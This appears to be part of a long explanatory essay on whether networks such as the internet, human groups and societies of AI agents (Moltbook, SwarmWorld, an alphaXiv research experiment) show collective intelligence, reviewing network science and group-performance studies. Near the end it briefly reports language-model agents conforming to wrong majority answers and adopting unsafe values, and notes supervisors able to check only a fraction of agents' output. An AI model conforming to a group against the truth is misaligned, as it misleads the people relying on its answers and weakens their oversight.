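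Other researchers had just reported a similar pattern in maps of the internet. Smith compares the effect on the field to that of the Bellcore recordings, because researchers had assumed that the wiring was random, as they had with the traffic. Some later studies also found the pattern in records of brain activity, which made it tempting to conclude that the internet and the brain share a form of organisation.

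But hubs don't show that a network is a mind. Barabási and Albert also found them in a network of film actors, where two actors are linked if they have appeared in the same film. A new actor is more likely to work with a busy actor than with one who hardly works, and that is enough to produce hubs.

The internet may not have the pattern at all. Walter Willinger, who had worked on the Bellcore recordings, argued in 2009 with David Alderson and John Doyle that the maps were unsuitable for drawing this conclusion. Researchers had made them with traceroute, a tool engineers use to find faults. It lists the addresses a packet passes on its way to a destination, but it wasn't designed to count a router's connections and can't detect some of the equipment in between.

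If 200 routers each have one cable to the same hidden switching system, traceroute shows every router as a direct neighbour of the other 199. The map then has 19,900 links where there are only 200 cables, and every router looks like a huge hub. Traceroute can also list one router as several, because a router has a different address for each of its connections.

Willinger and his colleagues also argued that engineering limits can produce a very uneven distribution of links without the rule that Barabási and Albert proposed. A router can handle only a certain amount of traffic, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones, but not many fast ones. Companies therefore tend to put routers with many connections at the edge of the network, where they gather traffic from customers, and to build the core from routers with a few very fast connections. The resulting network can have as many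 hubs as a scale-free one, but in different places. Destroying the best-connected router in a scale-free network may break up the network, whereas destroying a hub at the edge mostly cuts off its own customers.

This objection applies to the physical internet, not to links between web pages, where the evidence for hubs is much stronger. But even a perfect count of links would show only how many each member of the network has, not how the network grew or what the links do. We need to know what the links do to compare the network with the brain.

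### Brains, traffic jams and sandpiles

Some neuroscientists think that brains work close to a phase transition, an abrupt change in a whole system's behaviour when one quantity passes a threshold. In a brain, the quantity is the average number of other nerve cells that each active cell sets off. If it is 0.9, one active cell leads to an average of ten firings, including its own. If it is 0.99, the average is 100. At exactly 1 the average has no limit, and above 1 the activity can spread as it does in a seizure. A system at the threshold is called critical.

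In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex came in all sizes, as one would expect near the threshold. The sizes followed a power law, with many small bursts and few large ones, the same kind of curve as the heavy-tailed file transfers. Simulations suggest that a signal in a critical network can travel a long way without setting off the whole network, which would let the network respond to both weak and strong signals. The hypothesis is still controversial, partly because noisy systems far from a threshold can produce similar curves.

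Physicists have found comparable behaviour in congested computer networks. A simple example is a square grid of computers, 100 on each side, whose edges wrap around so that every computer has four neighbours. Packets go to random destinations, and an average trip takes 50 steps, so each packet has to be passed on 50 times on average. Since each computer can pass on only one packet per time step, the network can handle at most one new packet per computer every 50 steps. Below that rate packets get through, but above it the queues keep growing.

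Real traffic shows hints of such a threshold. Smith describes a study of internet traffic in which Takayasu, Takayasu and Fukuda found that the effect of a burst lasted longer as the flow increased to about 500 kilobytes a second, then became shorter at higher flows. They interpreted this as a phase transition between free and congested flow. Smith agrees with many of the criticisms of this kind of research, such as that many of the models use unrealistically simple networks and leave out the way TCP makes computers send data more slowly.

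Even if the internet and the brain are both critical, it doesn't follow that the internet thinks, because a pile of sand can be critical too. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a computer model in which grains fall one at a time onto a grid. When a square has four grains, it topples and sends one to each of its neighbours, which may then topple as well. Grains that go over the edge are lost. At first little happens, but the pile grows until a single grain can cause an avalanche of almost any size, and the sizes roughly follow a power law. The pile reaches this critical state without anyone tuning it.

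The sandpile has many simple parts, local interactions, cascades of all sizes and a critical state that nobody designed, but it doesn't solve problems or want anything. Criticality might still be one of several things a brain needs. If so, finding that the internet was far from critical would count slightly against its having a brain-like mind, but finding that it was critical would be very weak evidence for one, because sandpiles and motorways may be critical too.

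### What would count as evidence

A better test would look at what the network does with its information. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) moves toward such a test by listing the functional components a society would need for a metabolism and a nervous system. He also treats the market as a control system with no central controller. A control system compares what it detects with a target and acts to reduce the difference, so one can test whether a system does this by disturbing it and seeing whether it moves back toward the target.

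Evidence of a mind at the level of the network should include at least the following:

1. The network stores information about the world and uses it to guide action. If someone changes the stored information, the action changes to match.
2. The network keeps pursuing a result when conditions change, and finds new means when the old ones fail.
3. The network corrects errors in its performance as a whole, as well as faults in single parts.

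The sandpile will pass some of these tests unless we apply them fairly strictly. The positions of its grains are a kind of record of the past, and they determine what the next grain will do. If someone flattens the pile, it builds up again. But the positions of the grains don't represent anything outside the pile, and the pile has only one way to recover. It doesn't look for more grains when they stop falling, whereas a rat looks for more food when its supply stops.

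The internet passes parts of the test. Its routers send data around broken lines, and TCP reduces congestion for everyone, although no computer measures congestion across the whole network. But engineers designed these abilities. To show that a mind had emerged from the network, we would need to find abilities they had not designed.

Heylighen's example, the market, does better. After a bad harvest the price of wheat goes up. Merchants bring wheat from elsewhere, bakers use other grains and farmers plant more the next year. The price carries information about the shortage, and people's responses to it shrink the shortage without anyone having to organise them. It is harder to say what the market's goal is. It can't be to feed people, since merchants will ship wheat out of a hungry town if buyers elsewhere can pay more. If the goal is to balance supply and demand, the market may be no more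 of an agent than List's thermostat.

A network can appear to pursue a goal under changed conditions because its users are pursuing that goal. The internet activist John Gilmore famously said that the Net treats censorship as damage and routes around it. When a government blocks a website, copies often do appear elsewhere, and people find ways to reach them. The people who copy the site want others to read it, and the people who look for it want to read it, so we don't need to suppose that the network wants anything. The evidence that the network has a goal of its own would be stronger if none of its users, companies or governments was trying to achieve the result.

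## Whether groups of people and machines outperform their members

A network can be good at solving problems without having a goal of its own. Researchers can test this kind of intelligence by giving the same puzzle to a group and to each of its members separately. The best-known experiments on groups instead test whether some groups are generally cleverer than others.

### A general ability in groups

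People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip, and finished by playing draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks and finished with an architectural design problem.

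Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. Woolley and colleagues then used factor analysis to find the single score that best accounted for a group's results on all the tasks at once. This score, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second. The figure for individual intelligence tests is usually between 30% and 50%. (The work groups in which Engel and Malone measured Φ took tests of the same kind.)

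Across both studies, a group's *c* correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of its cleverest member (0.19), so neither accounted for more than about 4% of the differences in *c* between groups. *c* was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. *c* also predicted groups' results at draughts much better than the members' intelligence did.

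The 43% is an average of very different figures. Squaring a task's correlation with *c* gives the share of the variation on that task that *c* accounts for. In the first study, the shares were:

| Task | Correlation with *c* | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

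Crede and Howardson raised this kind of objection in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), which re-examined six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. The 43% is also less impressive than it looks. Even if the five tasks had nothing in common, the best single score would account for at least 20% of the variation, because it could simply match the results of one task.

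Crede and Howardson also suspected that the correlations were inflated because the observations were nested in clusters and some groups apparently hadn't tried very hard. To illustrate the effect of low effort with invented numbers, if 4 groups in 40 are bored and score two standard deviations below their usual level on every task, otherwise unrelated tasks will have a correlation of about 0.26, close to the 0.28 in the first study. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data don't support this explanation, but they agreed that the measures needed improving.

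In a later, much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how a group's members worked together was the best predictor of its score and about twice as important as their individual skill.

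The size of this analysis doesn't settle the argument, because the team pooled only its own studies. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) note that all 22 used the same set of online tests, and that most of the published studies the analysis left out had reached different conclusions. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by outsiders had failed at least partly. The original team has since reported a more complicated structure in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), where a hierarchical model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, fit the same 22 studies better than other plausible models.

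The best-supported finding is that how people work together affects how well their group does, at least on puzzles and similar tasks. It is much less certain that each group has one general level of intelligence. The 2021 review found a correlation of only 0.26 between *c* and performance on later tasks, while earlier reviews had found one of 0.28 between group performance and the members' average intelligence. In the five samples that allowed a direct check, though, members' intelligence predicted almost none of the variation in group performance.

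None of this shows that groups beat their best members. A weak link between *c* and the cleverest member's intelligence could even mean that groups ignore that member, since their results then wouldn't depend on how clever that member is. Woolley and colleagues had 63 people try the design problem alone, but they report how well intelligence predicted those people's scores, not whether the groups scored higher.

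### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The simplest way for a group to beat its best member is to take an average. Suppose four people guess that a 500-kilogram bull weighs 470, 490, 520 and 540 kilograms. The average is 505, which is closer than any single guess because the low guesses offset the high ones. But suppose the bull has an unusually thick coat, which adds 60 kilograms to everybody's guess. The average is now 565, which is worse than two of the guesses and more than twice as far off as the best one, 530.

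Adding people helps in the first case but not much in the second. If each person's guess is typically *s* kilograms out, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* guesses is typically out by *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With an *s* of 20 kilograms:

| People | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 kg | 20 kg |
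| 4 | 10 kg | 13.2 kg |
| 16 | 5 kg | 10.9 kg |
| 100 | 2 kg | 10.1 kg |
| 10,000 | 0.2 kg | 10 kg |

With a correlation of 0.25, no crowd can do better than four independent people, however large it is.

Linking people together tends to give them the same errors. If people are estimating a number and the first to speak says 600, which is far too high, the others will probably raise their guesses. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of research on human, AI and mixed groups, cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) on this kind of social influence. Once people could see one another's answers, the range of opinion narrowed and people became overconfident, but the group did not become more accurate. The overconfidence is understandable, because four people whose discussion has brought their guesses to between 560 and 570 seem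 to agree almost perfectly, and nothing in their answers shows that all four are far too high.

A group can also lose accuracy when its members all listen to the same person. Suppose 100 people start with independent guesses and argue until they agree, but one of them has half of all the influence and the other 99 share the rest equally. Their final answer will typically be off by about 10 kilograms, instead of the 2 they would have managed by averaging. A correlation of 0.25 between their guesses would have caused roughly the same error. Hemmatian and colleagues report more generally that connected groups reliably reach agreement, but reach the truth only if influence is spread widely enough.

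Discussion can help if one of the four has spent thirty years buying cattle and the other three listen. But then the group will do only about as well as its best member.

People who never speak to one another can still make the same errors if they use the same AI assistant. If they all ask it about the bull, its mistake will go into every answer. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), the other recent review of mixed groups, cites evidence that language models make people's writing more alike. It suggests that contributions written with AI may be less diverse than their number implies.

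### Simple programs among people

Sometimes a group needs less agreement, and a machine can reduce it. Suppose four people stand in a row and must each choose red or blue so that no two neighbours match, but each can see only the people next to them. They start with red, blue, blue, red. The two in the middle clash, but neither gains by switching because they would then clash with the person on their other side. The two at the ends have no reason to switch, so the group is stuck even though everyone is behaving sensibly.

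Now the person at the right-hand end switches to blue for no reason. This makes things worse by adding a second clash. But the third person, who now has blue on both sides, can switch to red, which solves the row.

In 2017, Shirado and Christakis put simple bots into networks of people who were playing a colouring game of this type. Some of the bots occasionally chose a colour at random, and Hemmatian and colleagues report that this noise helped the people coordinate faster. These bots helped by sometimes making moves that a sensible player would avoid, even though they didn't know the solution. A bot that always moved at random would presumably break solutions as fast as it made them possible.

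This is good evidence that a mixed group can have an ability that its members lack, since the group solves a problem that none of them can see as a whole. The emergence is weak, because anyone can follow the four-person example by hand.

Simple programs can also interfere with one another. Also in 2017, Tsvetkova and colleagues described Wikipedia bots that kept undoing one another's edits, sometimes for years. For example, one bot might change a link from "Football" to "Association football" and another might change it back. Each would be doing what its programmer intended, but neither would have a rule for detecting that it had made the same correction a hundred times. Two people would probably get tired or start an argument, and either would bring the problem to someone's attention.

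Both studies examined programs that followed simple rules, so they can't show what today's AI agents would do. An agent built on a language model could read the other bot's edit history and ask it to stop. But two agents can each do their job well and still leave the network worse off, however clever they are.

A machine can harm a group by helping its members. In an experiment published by Shirado and colleagues in 2023, pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate with each other. Yasseri and colleagues report that help with steering made drivers less likely to give way in return when the other driver gave way, and that this continued after the help was switched off.

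### One person with one AI system

Experiments in which a person works with an AI system give the most direct comparison between a group and its best member. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled many such experiments and, according to Yasseri and colleagues, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

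Suppose, for example, that a person gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, an AI system gets 850 right, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 595 |
| Only the AI is right | 255 |
| Only the person is right | 105 |
| Both are wrong | 45 |

The person and the AI disagree on 360 questions. If the person tosses a coin each time, the pair will get 775 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI. If the person always accepts the AI's answer, the pair will get 850, the same as the AI alone. For the pair to beat the AI, the person has to recognise when the AI is wrong. If the person could do this perfectly, the pair would get 955.

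In the pooled results, combining people with AI worked better for creating content than for making decisions, where it led to losses. This is possibly because two contributors can each write part of a document and keep the best of both, while a decision usually requires choosing one option.

These experiments tested models from before 2025, so they are mostly outdated as a guide to how good AI systems are. But the arithmetic still applies. If the AI in the example gets 950 questions right instead of 850, only 35 questions remain that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, so even perfect judgement would add little. Better AI therefore makes it harder for the pair to beat its better member, unless the person is strong where the AI is weak.

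A 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, cited by Hemmatian and colleagues, is more encouraging. It combined the judgements of people and AI systems on written descriptions of medical cases. The combinations made more accurate diagnoses than people or AI systems alone, provided that the people and the AI systems made different enough errors. As with averaging guesses of the bull's weight, nobody has to decide who is right in a particular case.

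### Which arrangements help

The best way to connect a group depends on the problem. People looking for a good solution are a little like walkers looking for the highest ground in fog. If there is only one hill, they should stay in close touch and follow whoever is highest. If there are many, the same policy will take everyone up the first decent hill that anyone finds. Mason and colleagues showed something like this in 2008. Densely connected groups did best on easy problems, and groups with longer paths between members did better on hard ones because they took longer to settle on one answer.

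How people copy one another also affects how well a group does. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, groups do best when their copying habits offset the weaknesses of their network. If everyone can see everyone else, following the majority works better than imitating whoever is currently doing best, because the group keeps considering more options. Another solution is to let people work separately first and connect them later.

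Speed is one of the problems that mixed groups have and ordinary groups don't. Programs can exchange messages and settle on an answer before the people have properly started looking for one. Hemmatian and colleagues therefore suggest making the machines wait at checkpoints set to a human pace, although this is a conjecture that needs testing.

The connection between people and machines can also limit the whole group. Suppose that an answer depends on 1,000 bits of information held by the programs, and the people can take in 10 bits a second. The people will need at least 100 seconds to get the whole answer, however fast the programs are. Hemmatian and colleagues draw on information theory for the general result that a network can't work out a shared answer faster than its tightest bottleneck allows. They suspect that in mixed groups the bottleneck is usually the link between people and machines.

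The same limit affects somebody who directs a team of AI agents. If ten agents each produce ten pieces of work an hour and their supervisor can check twenty, four-fifths of the work goes unchecked. Adding agents increases both the output and the number of errors that nobody catches. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest giving people different jobs depending on what is most likely to go wrong. A person should control what goes in and out if the danger is a flood of poor information, and check the results if the danger is undetected mistakes.

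The proportion of machines also seems to matter. In experiments, adding a few simple programs to a group of many people has helped, but Hemmatian and colleagues report that trust and shared understanding suffer when people are in the minority. People also behave differently when they know that a partner is a machine. In a 2019 experiment that Yasseri and colleagues describe, bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate in a repeated game, but they lost this advantage when players learned they were playing with bots.

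Some evidence suggests that mixed groups can do something that neither people nor machines do alone. Shiiku and colleagues (2025) compared groups of people, groups of AI systems and mixed groups on a creative task over many rounds. The AI groups started more varied than the mixed ones but became more uniform, and the mixed groups kept their variety the longest. Hemmatian and colleagues consider this the clearest case of a mixed network that doesn't behave like an average of its parts. It is weaker evidence of intelligence than the diagnoses, because variety helps in finding new solutions but isn't itself a solution.

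Much of the advice about mixed groups is still informed guesswork. Hemmatian and colleagues catalogue 11 arrangements and label their predictions for five of them as conjectures. Most of the experiments on mixed groups have been small and short, and nobody knows how well the results apply to large networks that last for years. Some of the evidence about wiring comes from groups made only of AI agents, which may not behave like groups that include people.

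### From clever groups to a single mind

These experiments show that a group can be intelligent in the sense of beating its best member, but they provide much less evidence about whether it is an agent. Hemmatian and colleagues define a network's collective cognition as its capacity to pursue, as a unit, the goal for which it was assembled, and they make no philosophical claim about minds. In an experiment, the researchers choose that goal and the players agree to it. The people in the colouring game wanted to solve the puzzle because the researchers had asked them to, so their success can't show that the network wanted anything.

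A single factor in a group's scores doesn't show that it has a single mind either. Towns with good libraries probably tend to have good parks and roads too, and a factor analysis might find one score that predicts all three. That score would mostly reflect how much money the towns had, and it wouldn't be evidence that they had minds. Similarly, *c* may reflect how well people listen or how hard they try.

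To test whether a group has a goal of its own, researchers would have to pick a result that the group produces without any member trying to achieve it, block the usual route to that result, and see whether the group still reaches it another way. None of the studies described here did this.

Research on human groups also gives little support to Russell's suggestion that a mind would appear once enough people are connected. Hemmatian and colleagues report that adding members to a group brings smaller and smaller gains and can eventually make the group perform worse, because people spend more effort on coordination and feel less responsible for the result. The trend in small groups doesn't point towards a sudden change, though one might still occur in groups far larger than any researchers have tested.

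## Whether societies of AI agents become intelligent as a whole

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is far larger than any group in those experiments. An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, and the agents on Moltbook are built on language models. They browse the site, post and reply in a continuous loop, and nobody gives them roles or requires them to answer one another. If connecting enough capable units produces a mind, Moltbook is a reasonable place to look for one.

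The network has fewer active agents than its membership suggests. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the population at over two million. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found 1.6 million registered agents in records from January to March, of which 174,458, about one in nine, had posted or commented.

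### Exam questions on Moltbook

Li and colleagues tested whether the platform could outperform its best member. They added agents disguised as ordinary members, which posted problems with known answers and did not steer the discussion. The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering subjects from mathematics to the humanities. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many of the platform's agents run on.

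| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 questions that drew comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Moltbook: at least one comment was right | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| Moltbook: the thread as a whole was right | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The first column mostly reflects the lack of comments, which 98.4% of the posts never received, so it shows very little about the agents' intelligence.

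The second column is fairer, but the numbers are very small. Of the 35 questions, the threads got 3 right, GPT-5.2 got 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 7. When the researchers ran GPT-5.2 on the same questions for another part of the study, it got only 3. So the threads may have been about as good as GPT-5.2, but there is no evidence that they beat the best model, as collective intelligence would require. In at least one thread, a commenter gave the right answer but the discussion did not settle on it.

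A language model acting as judge classed 76.5% of the 111 comments as superficial or irrelevant, and found correct reasoning in only four. To check whether the discussions contained useful hints, Li and colleagues removed every comment that gave an answer outright, then showed the rest to nine models along with the questions. Three models did better with the comments than without them, one did the same and five did worse. Their combined number of right answers fell from 57 to 54.

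The second test needed only primary-school arithmetic, but the researchers' agents scattered the necessary facts over several comments. For example, they might ask in a post how many points a basketball player called Ara scored in four years, and state in separate comments that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points a game. (The answer is 3,360.) Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from any other agent. The other 10 got 17 comments, of which 12 attempted an answer and 11 were right.

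In the third test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no reply. The other 15 got 17 comments in total, but only 6 continued the count correctly. Most of the other comments were off-topic or spam.

The agents seldom tried to combine facts from different comments, but they evidently could, since they succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts. Lack of engagement was common across Moltbook, where Lu and colleagues found that 93.5% of all posts had no replies. The researchers' exam questions went without replies slightly more often than that, and their other two kinds of post did so less often.

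### Hubs and spectators

Lu and colleagues blame the shape of the network, and in particular its hubs. They treat each thread as a group, made up of the author and everyone who comments within the same hour, and they score how equal the members are:

1. Count how many threads each member has joined across the whole platform.
2. Take the average difference between two members.
3. Divide it by twice the members' average count, and subtract the result from 1.

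With invented numbers for three groups of five:

| Threads each member has joined | Score |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 |
| 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.56 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.05 |

Moltbook's average was 0.41, and Reddit's was 0.52. The highest average, 0.69, came from a conference where 403 people wore sensors that recorded who was standing near whom. Reddit is a better comparison because people there also talk in threads, while people who spend a few days in the same building are bound to mix fairly evenly. The gap between Moltbook and Reddit is less than half the gap between Moltbook and the conference.

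The score also depends only on how often members join threads, not on what they say. A thread in which one very active agent taught four newcomers would score as badly as one in which it ignored them. Li and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, having found that popular posts attracted more repliers but hardly any more conversation. Even the posts with the most upvotes had an average depth of only 1.5, where 1 means that agents reply to the post but not to one another.

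Lu and colleagues then ran 1,040 simulations, each with 100 very simple agents, to see how a new norm spreads. In half of the runs, the agents met in pairs, and each meeting with a follower of the norm had a 5% chance per round of converting an agent. In the other half, they met in groups of three or five, and an agent converted only if most or all of the others in its group (both of them, in a group of three) were already followers.

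When 5% of the agents followed the norm at the start, it spread to over 90% of the population if agents met in pairs but to less than 2% if they met in groups. When 15% followed it at the start, it reached 97% in groups of three. The jump occurs because the chance of meeting two followers at once rises with the square of their number, from 1 in 400 when 5% of agents are followers to about 1 in 44 when 15% are. Lu and colleagues put the phase transition, where agents start adopting the norm faster than they drop it, at just under 10% for groups of three.

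This shows that a norm can have a threshold, but not that hubs silence Moltbook, because none of the 1,040 simulations included a hub. The pairs and the groups also followed different rules for adopting the norm, so the shape of the network may not explain the difference between them. And a small band of followers did much better in pairs, which counts against Lu and colleagues' advice that designers should make agents negotiate in groups.

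Lu and colleagues' claim that Moltbook lies below a critical threshold comes from a separate formula, which combines the equality score with three other measures of the network. The formula includes quantities that nobody knows exactly. When they tried 500 combinations of plausible values, Moltbook always scored well below the conference, but the threshold fell between the two in only 31% of cases.

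Lu and colleagues did include a hub in experiments with 22 real language models. Every model produced practically the same equality scores, unsurprisingly, because the researchers had decided who would talk to whom. But when the agents discussed a norm of always stating their confidence as a percentage and numbering their points, nearly all the GPT-5.4 agents ended up in favour, and almost none of the GLM-5 agents did under identical conditions. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the structure determines which outcomes are possible and the model determines which one happens. If they are right, the agents' own character matters a good deal.

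It is also unclear how many independent agents Moltbook has. Lu and colleagues flagged 66% of the active ones as suspected puppets, accounts that seem to be run in a coordinated way, because they showed at least one of four warning signs: extreme posting volume, several posts within seconds, near-duplicate text, or posting in the same thread at the same time as a cluster of other accounts. Requiring two signs lowered the share to 37%, and requiring three flagged only 32 accounts. Activity was still very unequal after they removed the suspects. But they acknowledge that puppets may have produced many of the discussions with several members, in which case the other accounts talked with each other even less than it seemed.

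About 35% of the agents with profiles also had a verified Twitter or X identity, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign of a human operator. Groups with such operators scored no better for equality than the others. This is some evidence that the platform's design is at fault rather than the agents' limitations. But with only one platform to study, nobody can separate the effects of the agents' habits from those of the feed that determines which posts they see.

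### Agreement without instructions

Agents can coordinate much better than this when they see what all the others are doing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, asked groups of agents to choose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z". Half the agents started with each option. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the researchers had not told them to agree.

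In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

One formula describes nearly all the models. Let *m* be the lead of option k, meaning its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. The probability that the next agent chooses k is then

½ × [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

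The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when the input is large. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option.

If 30 agents out of 50 support k, *m* is 0.2. With a β of 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing k, which is less than k's present share of 60%, so the lead tends to shrink. With a β of 2, the chance is 69% and the lead tends to grow. If every agent updated at once and the results exactly matched the probabilities, k's share would develop like this:

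| Round | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% |
| 4 | 51% | 97% |

The threshold is at β = 1. For a small lead, tanh(β*m*) is about β*m*, so each round multiplies the lead by roughly β, and the lead grows only if β is above 1. This is the same kind of phase transition as in a magnet, where the atoms either point in random directions or line up. The emergence is weak, since anyone who knows β can calculate what the group will probably do.

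Complete agreement requires more than this. With a β of 2, k's share levels off at about 98%. In a group of 50, that leaves one dissenter, who will soon change their mind by chance. In a group of 1,000, it leaves about 21, who will almost never all change their minds at once. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that β has to be about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. The researchers estimate that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000.

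They compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people who can supposedly form a stable group without formal institutions. The comparison is generous to the agents, because each one saw a complete list of everybody's choices and had nothing else in the prompt to base its own choice on. A thousand people in a hall could probably settle on k or z too if they could all see a running count.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the particular limits are out of date. The finding about intelligence is also limited, because the task had no right answer and the group therefore could not outperform its best member. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that the results show "a basic ingredient" rather than an ability to work together on complex tasks.

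The same habit can do harm when there is a right answer. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the version of the study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, warns that such groups can agree unanimously on a wrong decision. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two later preprints suggest models conform to wrong answers and adopt unsafe values. As with the bull's thick coat, an error that all the agents share doesn't cancel out, however many of them you ask.

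Agents also don't agree reliably on every arbitrary question. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulations in which agents had to settle on a number and had no reason to prefer one over another. Agreement was unreliable even in runs without hostile agents, and it got worse as groups grew. Choosing between two options from a visible list is about the easiest version of the problem.

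### Agents that use one another's work

Agents can also coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment, which is called stigmergy. An ant, for example, lays a scent trail to food, and later ants follow and strengthen it without being told where to go.

In August 2026, Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler published a study of SwarmWorld, a simulated world in which language-model agents develop technology partly in this way. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, explains that the researchers compared agents that worked alone with agents that shared communication, a culture and a world. The shared world served as an external memory, so agents could benefit from the work of others they had never exchanged messages with.

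The agents that shared a world built a broader and more resilient range of technologies than the isolated agents did, according to Envisioning, a technology research organisation. But the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best object.

Simple arithmetic suggests that agents gain more from sharing their work when they build a system of connected tools than when they look for a single outstanding design. If an agent working alone has a 5% chance of making an outstanding design, then 50 such agents have a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. They don't need to talk, and talking might even lead them all to try the same idea. But if a system needs five components that each take an agent ten days to develop, one agent needs 50 days, while five agents that can use one another's components need only ten.

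This study compared interacting agents with the best result from many isolated attempts, which is much harder to beat than one agent's typical result. This comparison makes the study good evidence that interaction itself can help, at least in a simulation.

The agents also specialised, although nobody had assigned them roles. Some explored, some built and some maintained what others had built. They formed lasting neighbourhoods, with a few local hubs and some agents that connected neighbourhoods. So a society of agents can have hubs and still be productive. Lu and colleagues describe a much more extreme case on Moltbook, where a few agents dominate the whole platform.

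Another way to make agents take account of one another is to charge them for acting. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market, Economy of Minds, in which agents bid for the chance to act and then gain or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute. An agent that keeps buying turns it can't use well should run out of money, while one that is good at a particular step can afford to keep doing it, so no central controller needs to know which agent is good at what.

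The researchers tested this on tasks in fields including mathematics, finance, scientific research and chip design. On several tasks, but not all, groups of agents with limited abilities outperformed a more powerful AI system working alone. This is the most direct evidence here of a group of agents beating a strong individual, although it comes from the institute's own news page. The researchers also designed the market and decided what counted as a contribution.

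### Twelve weeks of research on alphaXiv

A much more realistic experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where people discuss scientific papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Researchers at 35 laboratories set 936 AI agents to work on research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication. Together, the agents produced 936 papers and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves.

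The agents criticised one another's plans, shared programs and publicly withdrew mistaken claims, often before publication. One announced an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" so that others wouldn't rely on the error. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as its authors, editors and reviewers.

According to the Russian news article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. They gave these average marks out of 10:

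| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims that match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers, although the marks suggested that the agents were nearly as original as people. When they chose for themselves, the agents tended to pick small models and minor variations on existing tests.

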